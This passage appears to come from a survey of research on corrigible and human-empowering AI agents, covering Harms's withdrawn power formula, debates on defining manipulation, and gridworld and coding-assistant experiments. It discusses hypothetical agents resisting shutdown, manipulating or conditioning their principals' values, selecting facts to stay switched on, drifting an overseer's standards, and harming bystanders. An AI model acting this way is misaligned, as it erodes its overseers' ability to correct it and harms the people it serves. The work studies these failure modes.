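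Harms's example is a queen, Alice, who orders one of three dishes. She scores pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. Her servants bring what she ordered 70 per cent of the time and each of the other dishes 15 per cent. Her dinner is worth 44.5 on average. If she ordered according to a random queen's tastes, it would be worth 13.3, the average of the three scores. Her power is the difference, about 31. Servants who always bring what she orders raise her power to about 57. Servants who read her favourite from her face and bring it whatever she orders reduce her power to zero, although her dinner is then worth 80.

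The agent's score compares this power, averaged over all the values she might have, with what it would have been had the agent done nothing. It then multiplies the gain by a penalty factor for changing what she actually values:

score = (power with the agent's plan − power if it does nothing) × similarity

Similarity is 1 if the principal's values are likely to be the same as if the agent had done nothing, and approaches 0 as they diverge. One formula Harms suggests is e^(−D), where D is the divergence between the probabilities of her values with and without the agent's action.

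Suppose each dish is equally likely to have any score from −100 to 100. A queen's favourite then scores 50 on average, and her power is 75p − 25, where p is the chance that she gets her favourite. Suppose the agent thinks this queen has an 80 per cent chance of liking pizza best and a 10 per cent chance of liking each of the others best. It could put her through a conditioning programme that ends her ordering mistakes but swaps the probabilities for pizza and cake.

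| Plan | Power | Gain over doing nothing | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 23.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Make the servants reliable | 42.5 | 19.1 | 1 | 19.1 |
| Make them reliable and condition the queen | 50 | 26.6 | 0.23 | 6.2 |
| Read her face and ignore her orders | 0 | −23.4 | 1 | −23.4 |
| Force her to order pizza | 0 | −23.4 | 1 | −23.4 |

The power term alone gives the agent an incentive of 7.5 points to condition the queen, because a queen who never orders the wrong dish is easier to serve. With the penalty, the agent makes the servants reliable instead. Because each plan is compared with doing nothing, the penalty applies only to what the agent adds, and any plan that takes power away from the queen gets a negative score.

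A reader asked Harms why the agent wouldn't leave the principal's values alone and instead manipulate her orders, so that she always asked for the dish that is easiest to provide. As the last row shows, the agent would lose points by doing this, because an order that no longer depends on what she wants gives her no power.

Harms also draws v and v′ from a fixed list of possible values. If they came from the values the principal is actually likely to have, the agent could usually raise its score by making the principal's tastes more random. With a fixed list, changing those tastes doesn't in itself raise the score. But the agent would still change them whenever doing so had a useful side effect, which is why Harms added the penalty.

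The penalty discourages the agent from changing her values but doesn't rule it out. If a milder programme ended her mistakes and moved only ten percentage points from pizza to cake, similarity would be about 0.96 and the score about 25. The agent would choose that programme over only training the servants.

Harms applies the same measure to a shutdown button. The agent moves, then the principal, then the agent again. Even if the agent is almost sure that the principal wants it off, it doesn't shut down on its first move, because she would then get a shutdown whatever she did. It uses that move to help her express her wishes, and shuts down once she presses the button. But with many moves ahead, an agent that gives all of them equal weight may refuse to shut down, because its principal would lose a capable servant later. Harms therefore wants the agent to put most of the weight on the present.

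### What the penalty costs

The penalty does not distinguish between conditioning and honest teaching. If an honest philosophy course ended the queen's mistakes and changed her tastes as much as the conditioning programme did, it would also score 6.2. Harms calls this a bad feature, since the agent would avoid even a conversation about the history of philosophy. The agent might also make her unlearn anything she had learned from such a conversation.

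One commenter suggests that each order should allow the agent an ordinary amount of influence over its principal. An agent told to teach philosophy could then change its principal's mind about as much as a typical teacher would, and would ask if it was unsure how much she wanted. Harms thinks something like this might work, but that a propagandist could exploit it by rewarding agents for persuading their principals of certain views. An agent could then use all of its permitted influence to earn that reward.

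The penalty also discourages the agent from defending its principal against other people. Suppose a propagandist will change the queen's preference from pizza to cake unless the agent keeps him out. If the agent did nothing, she would end up with the values he gave her, so similarity is now measured against those. If the agent makes the servants reliable and blocks him, similarity falls to 0.23 and the score to 4.5. If it lets him in, it scores the full 19.1. Harms notes that the agent couldn't even let her use a fortress it had built for her, and might end up manipulating her on the propagandist's behalf.

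To fix this, he suggests comparing her values with what they would be if the agent froze for one minute, rather than if it never acted. The propagandist can't do much in a minute, so the agent could build the fortress when she asked for it.

But a short comparison does not catch slow manipulation well. Suppose the agent shifted the queen's preference from pizza to cake in 100 equal steps and compared each step only with freezing for that step. The penalty would cut its score by less than 0.03 per cent per step, compared with 77 per cent if it made the whole change at once. The repair would therefore need a separate check on how far her values had moved over months or years.

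### Why Harms withdrew the formula

In 2025 Harms found a worse fault, in the part of the formula he had added to define having no power. Suppose the queen never orders the wrong dish, and the agent runs the kitchen and can read her face. The pantry also holds a spoiled dish that any queen would score at −100.

If the agent serves what she orders, the first average in the power formula is 50 and the second is 0, so her power is 50. The agent could instead serve the spoiled dish whenever her order matches her face, and what she ordered otherwise. In the second average, her order and face both reflect v′, so they always match and dinner is worth −100. In the first average, they reflect different tastes and match only a third of the time, so dinner is worth ⅔ × 50 − ⅓ × 100 = 0. Her power is then 0 − (−100) = 100.

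The agent doubles its score with a plan that, in real life, would give the queen spoiled food whenever she asked for what she wanted. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because her values never change. If the agent controlled a whole world instead of a kitchen, it would have a reason to ruin that world.

Dropping the second average removes this incentive, because obedience would score 50 and the spoiled dish 0. But if the principal's orders were vague, the agent would serve whatever most possible values have in common. Since most goals are easier to reach with more resources, it might gather power until she clarified her orders. Harms decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale. None of the researchers who had read it seemed to notice the fault, though he adds that few had checked the mathematics.

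In 2024 he had warned against training an AI on the formula, and preferred well-chosen examples of correctable behaviour. Withdrawing the formula therefore leaves most of the training plan unchanged, but it removes the only precise statement of what the examples should teach, and therefore any proof that the agent would have no incentive to manipulate its principal.

### Facts, plans and terminal values

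Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that Harms understated how bad the penalty is. Even plain facts can change what a person wants, so an agent that avoided changing her wants could hardly tell her anything.

Harms replied in the comments in 2026. He agreed that an AI could warp his values by telling him a series of facts, and said he wanted the penalty to prevent this. But he was referring only to terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not to plans for getting them. The agent could tell him that a shop was closed, because that would only change his plan to go there. But it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about their suffering, unless it had to counteract someone else's pressure on him.

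When Byrnes asked what made a goal terminal, Harms divided a person's planning into a model of the world, which can be true or false, and a part that judges how desirable outcomes are. Harms gave the example of a recent drive home, when he learned that an accident had closed the road and took a detour. The news changed his model and his route but not how he judged the outcomes. Byrnes then added a note to his essay saying he might have overstated the point. Byrnes still had no idea how to give the brain-like systems he studies a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

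Harms's reply works well for the closed road. It holds in general only if people's beliefs and their judgements of outcomes are separate enough that a fact can change one without the other, and if the agent can predict which one a fact will change. The pig example shows how hard these conditions can be to meet. If a woman already wants no creature to suffer, learning how pigs live changes only her plans. If she cares only about people and the story makes her care about pigs too, it changes her terminal values. The agent would say the same words in both cases, and even she may not know which description fits her.

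The reply also depends on a separate safeguard for the principal's plans. An agent that wants to stay switched on could tell her only the true facts that favour keeping it on. She would act differently but her values would not change, so the penalty would be zero. In Harms's design, the power term is supposed to prevent this by taking points from the agent if she leaves it on regardless of what she wants, but he has withdrawn that term. The distinction between plans and values answers Byrnes's complaint about ordinary information, but preventing the agent from selecting facts this way still requires a measure that nobody has yet written down correctly.

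### Monday's wishes and Tuesday's principal

A commenter on Harms's essays suggests a simpler way to avoid manipulation, which is for the agent to want whatever its principal currently wants. If she doesn't want anyone to manipulate her future values, the agent won't manipulate them, and if she wants protection from outsiders, it will provide that too.

Harms answers with an example in which, on Monday, he wants to become someone who will want to exercise on Tuesday. He doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons, so he doesn't ask it to. An agent that acts on his wishes might manipulate him overnight, since his wish on Monday seems to permit it. Harms thinks a correctable agent should ignore the wish and follow his instructions, even if his mistrust is unjustified.

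The commenter replies that someone who both wants and doesn't want such a change has confused wishes, and that a good agent would ask him to clarify them. Asking would settle many cases, but Harms points out that the agent may not be confused. The problem of fully updated deference then returns. If the agent could read his innermost desires and was confident that it understood them better than he did, it would have no need to ask and no reason to stop when he told it to shut down.

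Harms's answer depends on distinguishing a principal's wishes from her instructions, and he uses the difficulty of doing so as an argument against the commenter. For example, if a principal writes in her diary that she wants something done, it is unclear whether she has told the agent to do it. An agent that must wait for an instruction can at least treat the diary as private and ask. Harms also accepts that the agent could follow an explicit order to give its principal certain values in future. Once her values have changed, she may be unable to regret the order, so his design protects her from the agent's guesses about her wishes but not from her own instructions.

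### Gathering power in order to serve

Another reader doubts that a correctable agent would stay modest in what it acquires. An agent asked to fetch a cup of coffee might notice that it is less likely to fail if it has more coffee in reserve, and start to stockpile. It could do this openly, but openness won't stop it if it makes millions of decisions and people can review only a few.

Harms replies that fetching coffee is never the agent's real aim, just as someone who gets into a car to go shopping isn't trying to get into as many cars as possible. The agent would collect more coffee only if its principal could correct it just as easily afterwards. He also compares the agent's permissions to a whitelist. The agent assumes that actions are bad unless its principal has cleared them, so it doesn't need to foresee every kind of harm. The reader accepted this.

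Potham and Harms build the same restraint into their plan, in which the agent acquires resources only for its principal and at her direction. In one of their examples, an agent is using more than it needs. It believes it could cut its consumption to 80 per cent of the current rate with no significant drawback, or to 45 per cent if it became slow and stupid. It chooses 80 per cent, because a capable agent gives its principal more power, and checks with her that this is the right balance.

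The objection still has some force in this example. The agent has a reason to keep resources, because a more capable agent gives its principal more power. That could also become a reason to seek more resources, and only the agent's deference to her stops it from doing so. A whitelist reduces the number of decisions she has to review, but a useful agent will need permission for many kinds of action, and somebody has to decide how broadly each permission applies. If she approves "buying supplies", the agent has to judge how many supplies she meant, and she will see only some of those judgements.

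## Whether manipulation can be told apart from honest advice

Harms penalised every change to his principal's values because he knew of no formula that separates teaching from conditioning. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes doubts that anyone will find one. He looked for what the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a True Name, a definition exact enough that an AI could pursue it very hard and still produce what people meant by it. After trying every approach he could think of, Byrnes guesses that manipulation, empowerment and corrigibility have no True Names, or none that would help build safe AI.

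### Choices that seem to have no cause

Byrnes starts from the fact that people's goals are unsettled. A student who doesn't know what she wants from the next twenty years will work it out partly through the people she meets and the books she reads. Different people and books would lead her to different answers, so she has no settled goals that an influence could lead her away from.

People still feel that they can tell guidance from manipulation, and Byrnes traces this feeling to how we think about free will. When someone's behaviour surprises us, we tend to treat the unpredictability as a property of the person, much as we treat excitement as a property of birthdays. That person's choices then seem to begin with them, without earlier causes. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, we attribute the press to Bob's will rather than hers, and say that he manipulated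 her. But every choice has earlier causes. For example, an empty stomach releases a hormone that makes us want food, and a good teacher makes pupils want to learn. Byrnes thinks we also call an influence guidance if we like it and manipulation if we don't.

A system that models people well has little use for the idea of an uncaused choice. Byrnes compares such a system to a programmer writing an app's menus, who has no notion of letting the menus fulfil themselves. An AI that can predict how each message would change what a person wants may come to see that person similarly. He expects capable systems to develop concepts that match the world closely, but a wish not to manipulate people would depend on the idea of an uncaused choice, which doesn't match it closely.

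If so, such a wish won't restrain the system. Byrnes is working on an AI that would want people to feel good and would also want to respect their norms and preferences. He fears that it would gradually shift society's norms towards engineered bliss without ever breaking the norms of the day. He notes that most people who learn to predict what will change others' desires use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership.

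He is less sure of this last step than of the others. People have the same confused ideas about free will and can still be reliably helpful. Similarly, the moon seems to follow us when we walk at night, but people who see that illusion can still work at NASA. An AI might also keep a human-like notion of manipulation and do a great deal of useful work. But NASA's engineers ignore how the moon looks when they plot its path, and an AI planning a conversation might ignore its notion of manipulation and rely on its better model of the listener.

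One commenter offers a definition of deception that doesn't rely on free will. An AI deceives a person if it tells her falsehoods or half-truths that predictably give her wrong beliefs, and she then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the AI's preferences. Byrnes replies that he brought up free will mainly to make readers doubt that there must be something to define. He thinks we can't be sure that manipulation exists before we define it, whereas we can be sure that socks do.

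The commenter's definition still seems adequate for lies, because the AI can check a belief against the facts. It doesn't cover an AI that tells a person only true things, chosen to change what she cares about. Desires can't be false in the way beliefs can, so Byrnes's argument is much stronger for desires than for beliefs.

### What this means for measures of human power

Byrnes's argument is also a problem for empowerment, because every measure of a person's power assumes that she is free to choose among her options. For example, the channel capacity of someone with four reliable buttons is 2 bits, whichever one she is going to press. If an AI already knows that she will press the first, her other three options may not seem real. Byrnes makes this complaint about attainable utility preservation, a related method that penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve a range of goals.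 He says the method treats agents as free to choose and ignores the causes of their decisions.

Despite this objection, an agent can work out what would happen if a person pressed the second button, even if it predicts that they won't. An engineer can likewise work out what would happen if a valve opened when she knows it will stay shut. Heitzig and Potham's measure relies on similar calculations about goals. It already includes a model of how people choose, so better predictions would make its estimates more accurate.

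The more serious problem is that these measures mostly depend on what follows from a person's wishes, not on where the wishes came from. That is why Heitzig and Potham's measure stays the same if an AI changes only what someone wants. Byrnes finds the same gap in Abram Demski's earlier proposal that we recognise an agent when we can predict the result of its behaviour but not the steps it will take. If an AI brainwashes a person into wanting paperclips, and the person then thinks up a clever plan to make them, the person still passes this test.

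How the AI came to value human power also matters. If designers could write a formula for human power into the agent's objective, the formula would remain as the agent learned more about people. If they instead trained a network on examples of empowering behaviour, its idea of empowerment might rest on the same intuitions as ours, and might not survive as the network learned more. Today's language models get their aims from training, so Byrnes's worry applies more directly to them than to the agents in Heitzig and Potham's equations.

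### Parts of a mind that leave each other alone

Wentworth thinks a natural notion of non-manipulation probably exists, because any general intelligence would need one. He expects such an intelligence to break each problem into smaller ones and assign these to different parts of itself. A part could often do its own job better by taking over another. For example, if the part planning dinner could redirect the part paying the bills, dinner would get more effort but the bills would go unpaid. A mind whose parts constantly did this couldn't solve complicated problems. Since Wentworth expects strong general intelligence to be possible, he concludes that the parts must have some way to work together without manipulating each other. He guesses that different minds would arrive at much the same way, but admits that his argument gives little idea of what it is.

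Byrnes replies that the brain doesn't have separate parts of this kind. Someone drying a wet sweater before an evening out still has in the back of her mind that she wants to look nice, so she doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer. Wentworth answers that people do lose sight of the larger goal, and can become absorbed in a task that no longer serves it. Byrnes agrees, but says that they usually notice later and learn from the mistake. The only lesson he draws for AI is that it should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind, drop ideas that would offend her, and learn from its lapses, which many people already treat as the default plan.

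Another commenter argues that Wentworth's point holds even if a mind works on one problem at a time. A person who needs to buy food may tie a string around her finger as a reminder, but she doesn't seriously consider making herself sick so that she gets hungrier and buys more. She plans around her own memory and attention without working against her other interests, and this still needs an explanation.

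Even if minds share such a rule, it may not apply to an AI advising a person. The whole mind gives each of its parts a job, so manipulating a part means diverting it from that job. Nobody has given a person a job in this sense, and she is still finding out what she wants. Byrnes similarly argues that an AI that wants only paperclips would protect its goal from tampering but would have no experience of needing help to discover a goal.

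One commenter suggests that the parts might also leave each other alone simply because each plans with a limited list of actions. A route planner can choose "turn left" but has no option such as "make the driver want nothing except to go to the shop". Designers could build a route planner with this limit, but an adviser that can say anything does not have it.

### Changes of mind that a person would trust

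Demski would replace the idea of manipulation with that of an illegitimate change of mind. He starts from a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed for how people should regard their own future opinions:

P(claim | I will later give it probability x) = x

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a medicine works. Tonight she will read the results of a trial, which will leave her either 90 or 10 per cent sure that it does. If she learned now that she would end up at 90, she should move to 90 at once, because she trusts how the trial will change her opinion. She also can't expect the trial to raise or lower her estimate on average. The chance that she ends up at 90 must therefore be 25 per cent, since 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 10 = 30.

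Now suppose she will have dinner with a salesman who leaves everyone 90 per cent sure that his medicine works, whether or not it does. Knowing this gives her no reason to be more confident now. She doesn't trust the opinion she will have after dinner, so the change in her opinion is illegitimate. Demski's own examples of such changes include getting drunk and being gaslit. He extends the idea to changes in what people want, since many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more.

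This account doesn't depend on choices being uncaused. Under it, a change is also judged by people's views before it happens, so an AI can't pass the test by making them grateful for the change afterwards. Demski suggests training a fast but untrusted AI to predict the conclusions people would reach by a slower process they trust. Like the agent in the off-switch game, the AI would have a reason not to manipulate people, because manipulation would spoil the feedback it was learning from.

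Demski says it is still a big question what makes a change legitimate, and he expects the answer to be as complicated as human values. Byrnes thinks legitimacy is probably a more helpful idea than manipulation, but he doesn't regard it as a True Name, and he finds it too abstract to build into a brain-like AI. He finds a similar standard too abstract as well. Under that standard, an AI counsels a person if it moves her towards what she would conclude with unlimited time to reflect, and manipulates her if it moves her away from that conclusion. He adds that such reflection might have no definite result, or might drive her mad.

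People can also trust the wrong influences. If the salesman spends a year winning the woman's confidence before the dinner, she may expect him to improve her opinion, and the change will then pass Demski's test. To prevent this, the test would have to be based on what she would trust if she knew how he worked. An AI applying it to its own behaviour would have to judge honestly what people would trust if they knew how the AI worked.

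### Leaving the line to human judgement

Another commenter accepts that there is no sharp line between manipulation and helpful information, but thinks people can tell them apart well enough in practice. A user would tell her AI not to influence her in ways she would consider manipulative, and to ask her about borderline cases. She would then get a future she liked a lot, though perhaps not the one she would like best.

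Many cases of manipulation are clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes ways in which one person, Irving, might get another, Tonya, to do what he wants. He could make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, heighten her fear of the alternative, nag her, or make it clear that he will sulk if she refuses. Tonya could easily notice the nagging or the threat to sulk, so an AI can't show that it isn't manipulating someone merely by acting openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation becomes harder to distinguish from other kinds of social influence once we admit that it is sometimes overt.

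Consent might settle some of the harder cases. One commenter points out that when people agree to let therapists and coaches change them, we call the influence help. Another replies that some clients later feel their therapist manipulated them. When they agreed, they expected to find the changes beneficial, but they hadn't approved in advance of everything the therapist might do.

A harder test is an AI that follows the user's instruction but also has its own goal. One commenter imagines an AI that maximises the number of pink ponies in the world, using only methods that the user wouldn't consider manipulation at the time. The commenter expects this to lead to severe manipulation that the user would never object to. The defender of human judgement answers that an honest AI would have to tell the user that it kept presenting futures in ways that made ponies look good, and she could then tell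 it to stop. If she didn't, and it talked her into a future full of ponies, the defender argues that she evidently likes ponies.

The critic replies that the AI could steer the overseer away from asking, or arrange for someone else to ask. It could also commit in advance to a course of action that made the honest answer less alarming. The defender has in mind a different AI, which wants to follow the overseer's instructions more than it wants ponies. That AI would use all its intelligence to work out what she would object to, rather than to look for ways around her. They disagree more about how much the AI wants something other than to follow instructions than about whether people can recognise manipulation.

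Byrnes also objects that human judgement can itself shift. Suppose an overseer rejects any message that lies more than 1 unit from what she now finds acceptable, and each message she accepts moves her standard half a unit towards it. An AI whose messages are always exactly 1 unit away in the same direction can move her standard 50 units in 100 messages without a rejection. She could prevent this by judging every message by her original standard, but then she couldn't improve that standard. Byrnes is unsure how serious the problem is. An AI that cared about human judgement might or might not notice the drift and count it as bad.

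### Asking all of a person's possible future selves

In an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, their 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest a way to avoid subtle manipulation without having to recognise it. Their example is an advert that persuades a viewer, by means she wouldn't notice, that the world should be full of paperclips. She could have seen many other adverts instead, and beforehand she had no strong preference among them. After seeing almost any of them, she would think the paperclip world was bad. She would approve of it only after seeing that particular advert, so the AI should give her approval little weight.

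A commenter on Byrnes's essay, with low confidence in this reading, states the proposal as a rule. The AI takes an action only if the person's long-term future selves, across all the actions it could have chosen, would approve in aggregate. These future selves can ask the AI questions and get honest answers wherever a clear answer exists. The person decides who counts as her near-term future self, which may be a trusted AI, and that successor makes the next choice. She can also exclude future selves who have gone through something clearly unacceptable.

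The commenter illustrates the rule with an AI that can shift how much a person cares about cats compared with dogs. Her position starts at 0, and positive numbers mean she favours cats while negative ones mean she favours dogs. The first experience the AI gives her moves her by ½, the second by ¼ and the third by ⅛, and the AI chooses the direction each time. The AI wants to turn every dog shelter into a cat shelter, and she would approve only if her position were above ½. If the AI needed only the approval of the person she became, it could give her three experiences that favour cats, which would move her to ⅞, and she would approve.

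Under the proposed rule, the AI has to consider all eight sequences of experiences, which leave her at ±⅞, ±⅝, ±⅜ or ±⅛. If all eight are equally likely, her average position is still 0 and only two of the eight future selves approve, so the AI leaves the shelters alone. With more experiences, her possible positions spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the average stays at 0, so the AI still gains nothing by choosing the experiences that would win her over.

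The result is less clear if the experiences aren't balanced. Suppose one experience would move her by 1 towards cats, and none would move her towards dogs. If the AI gives equal weight to her having the experience and never having it, the average is 0.5. If the experience is strange and hard to arrange, and so gets a weight of only 0.1, the average is 0.1. If shielding her from it would be strange, and the experience gets a weight of 0.9, the average is 0.9. Somebody has to choose these weights, and the choice can determine what she is taken to want.

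Averaging can also reject good influences. Suppose only one of a hundred messages the AI could send contains a sound argument that would change a person's mind about how we treat animals. Her other ninety-nine future selves would outvote the one who heard it, just as they outvote the one who saw the paperclip advert. She could avoid this by deciding beforehand that she wanted to hear such arguments, but she would have to know enough to ask. The proposal therefore limits how far an AI can change a person's values but doesn't separate advice from manipulation. Harms's penalty has the same limitation, though it compares her values with what they would be if the AI did nothing, instead of with an average over the AI's options.

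Christiano and colleagues describe other difficulties in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. To protect a person from other manipulators, the AI would also have to consider what those manipulators could have done differently, and it may be unable to report this. And if most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, an AI that averaged over possible atmospheres might conclude that madness was the right result of human thought. They suggest that the AI should instead favour conditions close to those people are adapted to. They call the approach their current best guess and say that formalising it raises a great many complications. The commenter expects the approach to give terrible results with extremely intelligent systems if the only future selves are human, but thinks people could hand over to a trustworthy AI before systems become that intelligent.

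The proposal has one clear advantage against Byrnes's argument, which is that it doesn't need the person's choices to be uncaused. It varies what the AI does and treats her reactions as something the AI can predict. On this view, she has power if the AI does what she would approve of across many ways her life might go. The commenter admits that she might feel less powerful than if the AI did whatever she would end up liking.

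### Whether an agent with little to gain needs a definition

These replies aim to describe manipulation in a way that an AI could use to avoid it. Most designs for weakening the incentive are instead meant to give the agent no reason to manipulate anyone. If an agent gains nothing from any influence over its overseer, it gains nothing from manipulating her, however we define manipulation. In Holtman's car factory, for example, a round of lobbying loses the agent 2 points once the balancing payment is in place, whether we call the lobbying manipulation or honest persuasion.

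A rough definition of manipulation is also more useful when an agent has little to gain from manipulating. Suppose designers forbid a list of manipulative tactics, and finding one they forgot would take effort worth 2 points. An agent that could gain 27 points from manipulation would benefit from searching for one, while an agent that could gain only half a point would do better to obey. The same applies to the ponies, since the user's judgement protects her as long as the AI has little reason to get around it. Byrnes's own design is a hard case because his AI would have a strong desire about how people feel, and only its notions of respect would restrain that desire.

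But designers who want useful advice can't remove every gain from influence. They have to let the agent benefit from honest persuasion but not from manipulation, so they need to tell the two apart. Even the size of the incentive can depend on what they count as manipulation. The agent facing a stop on day 40 expects 67 points if it manipulates its overseer and 61 if it makes a truthful case. Suppose it could also send her an accurate message meant to frighten her, which would work 48 per cent of the time and again take 3 points. It would expect 65.8 points from sending that message. The incentive to manipulate her is then 1.2 points if the message counts as honest and 6 if it counts as manipulation.

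An agent may also manipulate people without gaining from it. Heitzig and Potham's agent, for instance, might happen to brainwash a person if doing so barely changed that person's power. The designers would have to describe what the agent should avoid, both to discourage manipulation and to test for it, because they can't count how often a trained agent manipulates people unless they can recognise when it does.

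Byrnes thinks an agent without strong desires about outcomes may not be able to do the most important work. In his lightly held opinion, people who solve hard new problems tend to care directly about the result, so he expects a useful AI to need some desires of this kind. If so, designers couldn't keep the incentive to manipulate near zero, and would have to rely more on a definition of manipulation.

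Human-empowering agents fall between these cases. Most lies lower their score, whether or not anyone has defined lying. Some lies raise it, such as the invented threat that gets two farmers to clear their channel. Designers can use a definition of deception against these lies, since the agent knows the threat is false. Heitzig and Potham's penalty for false expectations is already a partial definition of this kind. No comparable definition covers an agent that makes people want to save and never spend, which it could do without saying anything untrue. Cannell conceded that this sort of manipulation could sometimes maximise people's potential.

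## What experiments with human-empowering agents have found

Experiments could show whether human-empowering agents manipulate people in practice. So far researchers have mostly tested whether such agents are helpful, often in worlds too simple for manipulation to occur.

The early tests used games. Du and colleagues tried their assistant with simulated and real users in shared-control tasks such as the moon-landing game, where putting too much weight on empowerment made the assistant hover. Four years later, Myers and colleagues used gridworlds, in which agents move around a board of squares, and Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. According to Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, both groups produced helpful assistants, but neither measured the effect on anyone except the person being helped.

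### Opening a door and stepping aside

In 2025 Heitzig and Potham tested their own measure of human power in a small gridworld with one robot and one person. The person wants to reach a square behind a locked door that she can't open. The robot is rewarded only for her power. It doesn't know which square she wants to reach and counts every open square as a possible goal.

In all five training runs, each from a different random starting point, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way so that the human could pass. If it stayed in the doorway, she would be as stuck as before. Suppose she can reach four squares with the door locked and 16 with it open. If we ignore her mistakes and the discount for distance, her power rises from 2 bits to 4 only once the robot has stepped aside.

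Five successes are weak evidence of reliability. A robot that learned the right sequence in only 55 per cent of runs would still succeed five times in a row about once in 20 tries. The result also isn't evidence that this measure is better than simpler ones, since an agent that just counted reachable squares would have the same reason to open the door. The world as described has no messages for the robot to send and no stop button, so the experiment could not have detected manipulation.

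Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper adds only calculations, such as the one about pause and destroy buttons, and no trained agent. They leave empirical tests to a companion paper. They say researchers urgently need to study how human-empowering agents behave around real people in large, safety-critical settings.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Coding assistants often write a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, and the programmer who accepts it has to repair it. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make.

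Their method, Empower, looks for such places in programs people have already written. It picks a random point in a program, and a language model estimates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that follows. The researchers keep the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold and train the assistant to produce that text. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next six tokens each have a probability of 0.95. Their combined probability is 0.74. If the seventh token determines how the program sorts a list and has a probability of 0.3, the combined probability falls to 0.22, so the training example stops after six tokens.

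A person typing predictable text has little empowerment, meaning influence over what happens next. An assistant that types the text for her brings her sooner to a point where her choice matters.

The researchers first tested the method on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, simulating the programmer. Empower raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning on example programs. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the assistant, the share of problems solved at the first attempt was more than double that of the strongest alternative.

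In a later study, 18 people compared the Empower assistant with a strong alternative, and 14 of them (78 per cent) preferred it. If people had no preference, a result at least this favourable would occur about 1.5 per cent of the time. The assistant made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a rate 31 per cent higher, so they accepted about a fifth fewer in total, yet most still preferred it. Participants also deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted.

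None of these figures measures manipulation. Ellis and colleagues mention manipulation as a danger of training on people's preferences, and they offer their method as an alternative. Their method probably does give the assistant little reason to manipulate anyone, but more because of how the training works than because of its connection to human power. The assistant learns to reproduce text that a person wrote, and is not rewarded for any effect it has on the programmer. We can therefore learn little from these results about an agent that searches for whatever would increase a person's power.

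Predictable text can also contain important decisions. If nine out of ten programmers keep users' data indefinitely, the assistant may learn to write code that does the same, although a programmer might have wanted to think about that choice. She can reject the suggestion, but people often keep defaults out of inertia, as with organ donation.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping group, describes agents trained to increase their own power instead of a person's. It treats an agent's empowerment as the number of skills the agent could carry out from its current position. Agents trained to reach positions with many available skills developed behaviour that theorists had long predicted but rarely seen, such as gathering resources. In the survival game Crafter, they built a house. An agent gathering resources for a person might look much the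 same at first, which is the difficulty Cannell foresaw.

### Harm to people the agent does not count

Yang and colleagues asked what happens to other people when an agent empowers only one person. Their gridworlds contain an assistant, a user it tries to empower, and a bystander. The user and the bystander each follow planned routes to a goal square. They aren't competing, because they can share a square and they earn separate rewards. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal and earns reward only for the user's power.

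The researchers tried four measures of that power: an estimate of empowerment, the variance that Du and colleagues had used, the number of squares the user could reach, and the entropy of her possible end positions, which is higher when there are more of them and their probabilities are more even. For comparison, they ran an assistant that acted at random. They tested four settings, which differed in what the assistant could do.

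| What the assistant can do | What happened to the bystander |
|---|---|
| Walk around, and push or pull boxes | The assistant left a box blocking her corridor |
| Walk around, and push boxes but not pull them | She lost about as much power, although the assistant helped the user less |
| Move any box without being on the board itself | She lost power again |
| Move any box, or freeze the bystander for four steps | The assistant learned to freeze her, and did so more often as training went on |

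The bystander lost power in all four settings, whichever measure the assistant maximised, but the settings seem to involve two kinds of harm. The assistant gained nothing by blocking the corridor, since it would have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. It could also have pulled the box back, but had no reason to. The assistant was indifferent to the bystander both when it blocked the corridor and when it froze her, but it also had an incentive to freeze her, because the user's power rose as it did so more often.

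To see how much this depended on the layout, the researchers moved the key and the goal in the push-and-pull setting to make 110 versions. The assistant that maximised estimated empowerment reduced the bystander's power in 106 of them, or 96 per cent. In the other four, the goal was in the corridor, where the assistant couldn't push the box. The harm persisted when the two people had different goals. However, the researchers had designed the basic layout by hand to include a narrow passage, and started the user trapped in a corner to make the contrast stark. They say the harm doesn't occur in every layout, so the 96 per cent isn't an estimate of how often it would happen elsewhere.

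They also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose power. Suppose an assistant increases the user's power at her expense four more times than a reference assistant would, taking at least 0.3 bits from her each time. If all the other differences between the two assistants give her back at most 0.5 bits, she ends up with at least 0.7 bits less power than she would have with the reference assistant. The proof does little more than add up gains and losses, but it shows what designers would have to estimate before using such an assistant around other people.

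#### What it costs to protect bystanders

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This worked well for the bystander, though Yang and colleagues had expected it to be only a partial fix. In 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where she had lost power, the new assistant increased her power, and in the rest it had no significant effect on it.

As a result, the user earned significantly less reward than she did with an assistant devoted to her, while the bystander earned significantly more. In one layout shown in detail, both still did better than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the user's loss is a fault, since an assistant that allows it may fit society's values better. They also doubt that the method would work well with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what each of them can do. The push-only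 setting shows that limiting the assistant's abilities was no better as a remedy.

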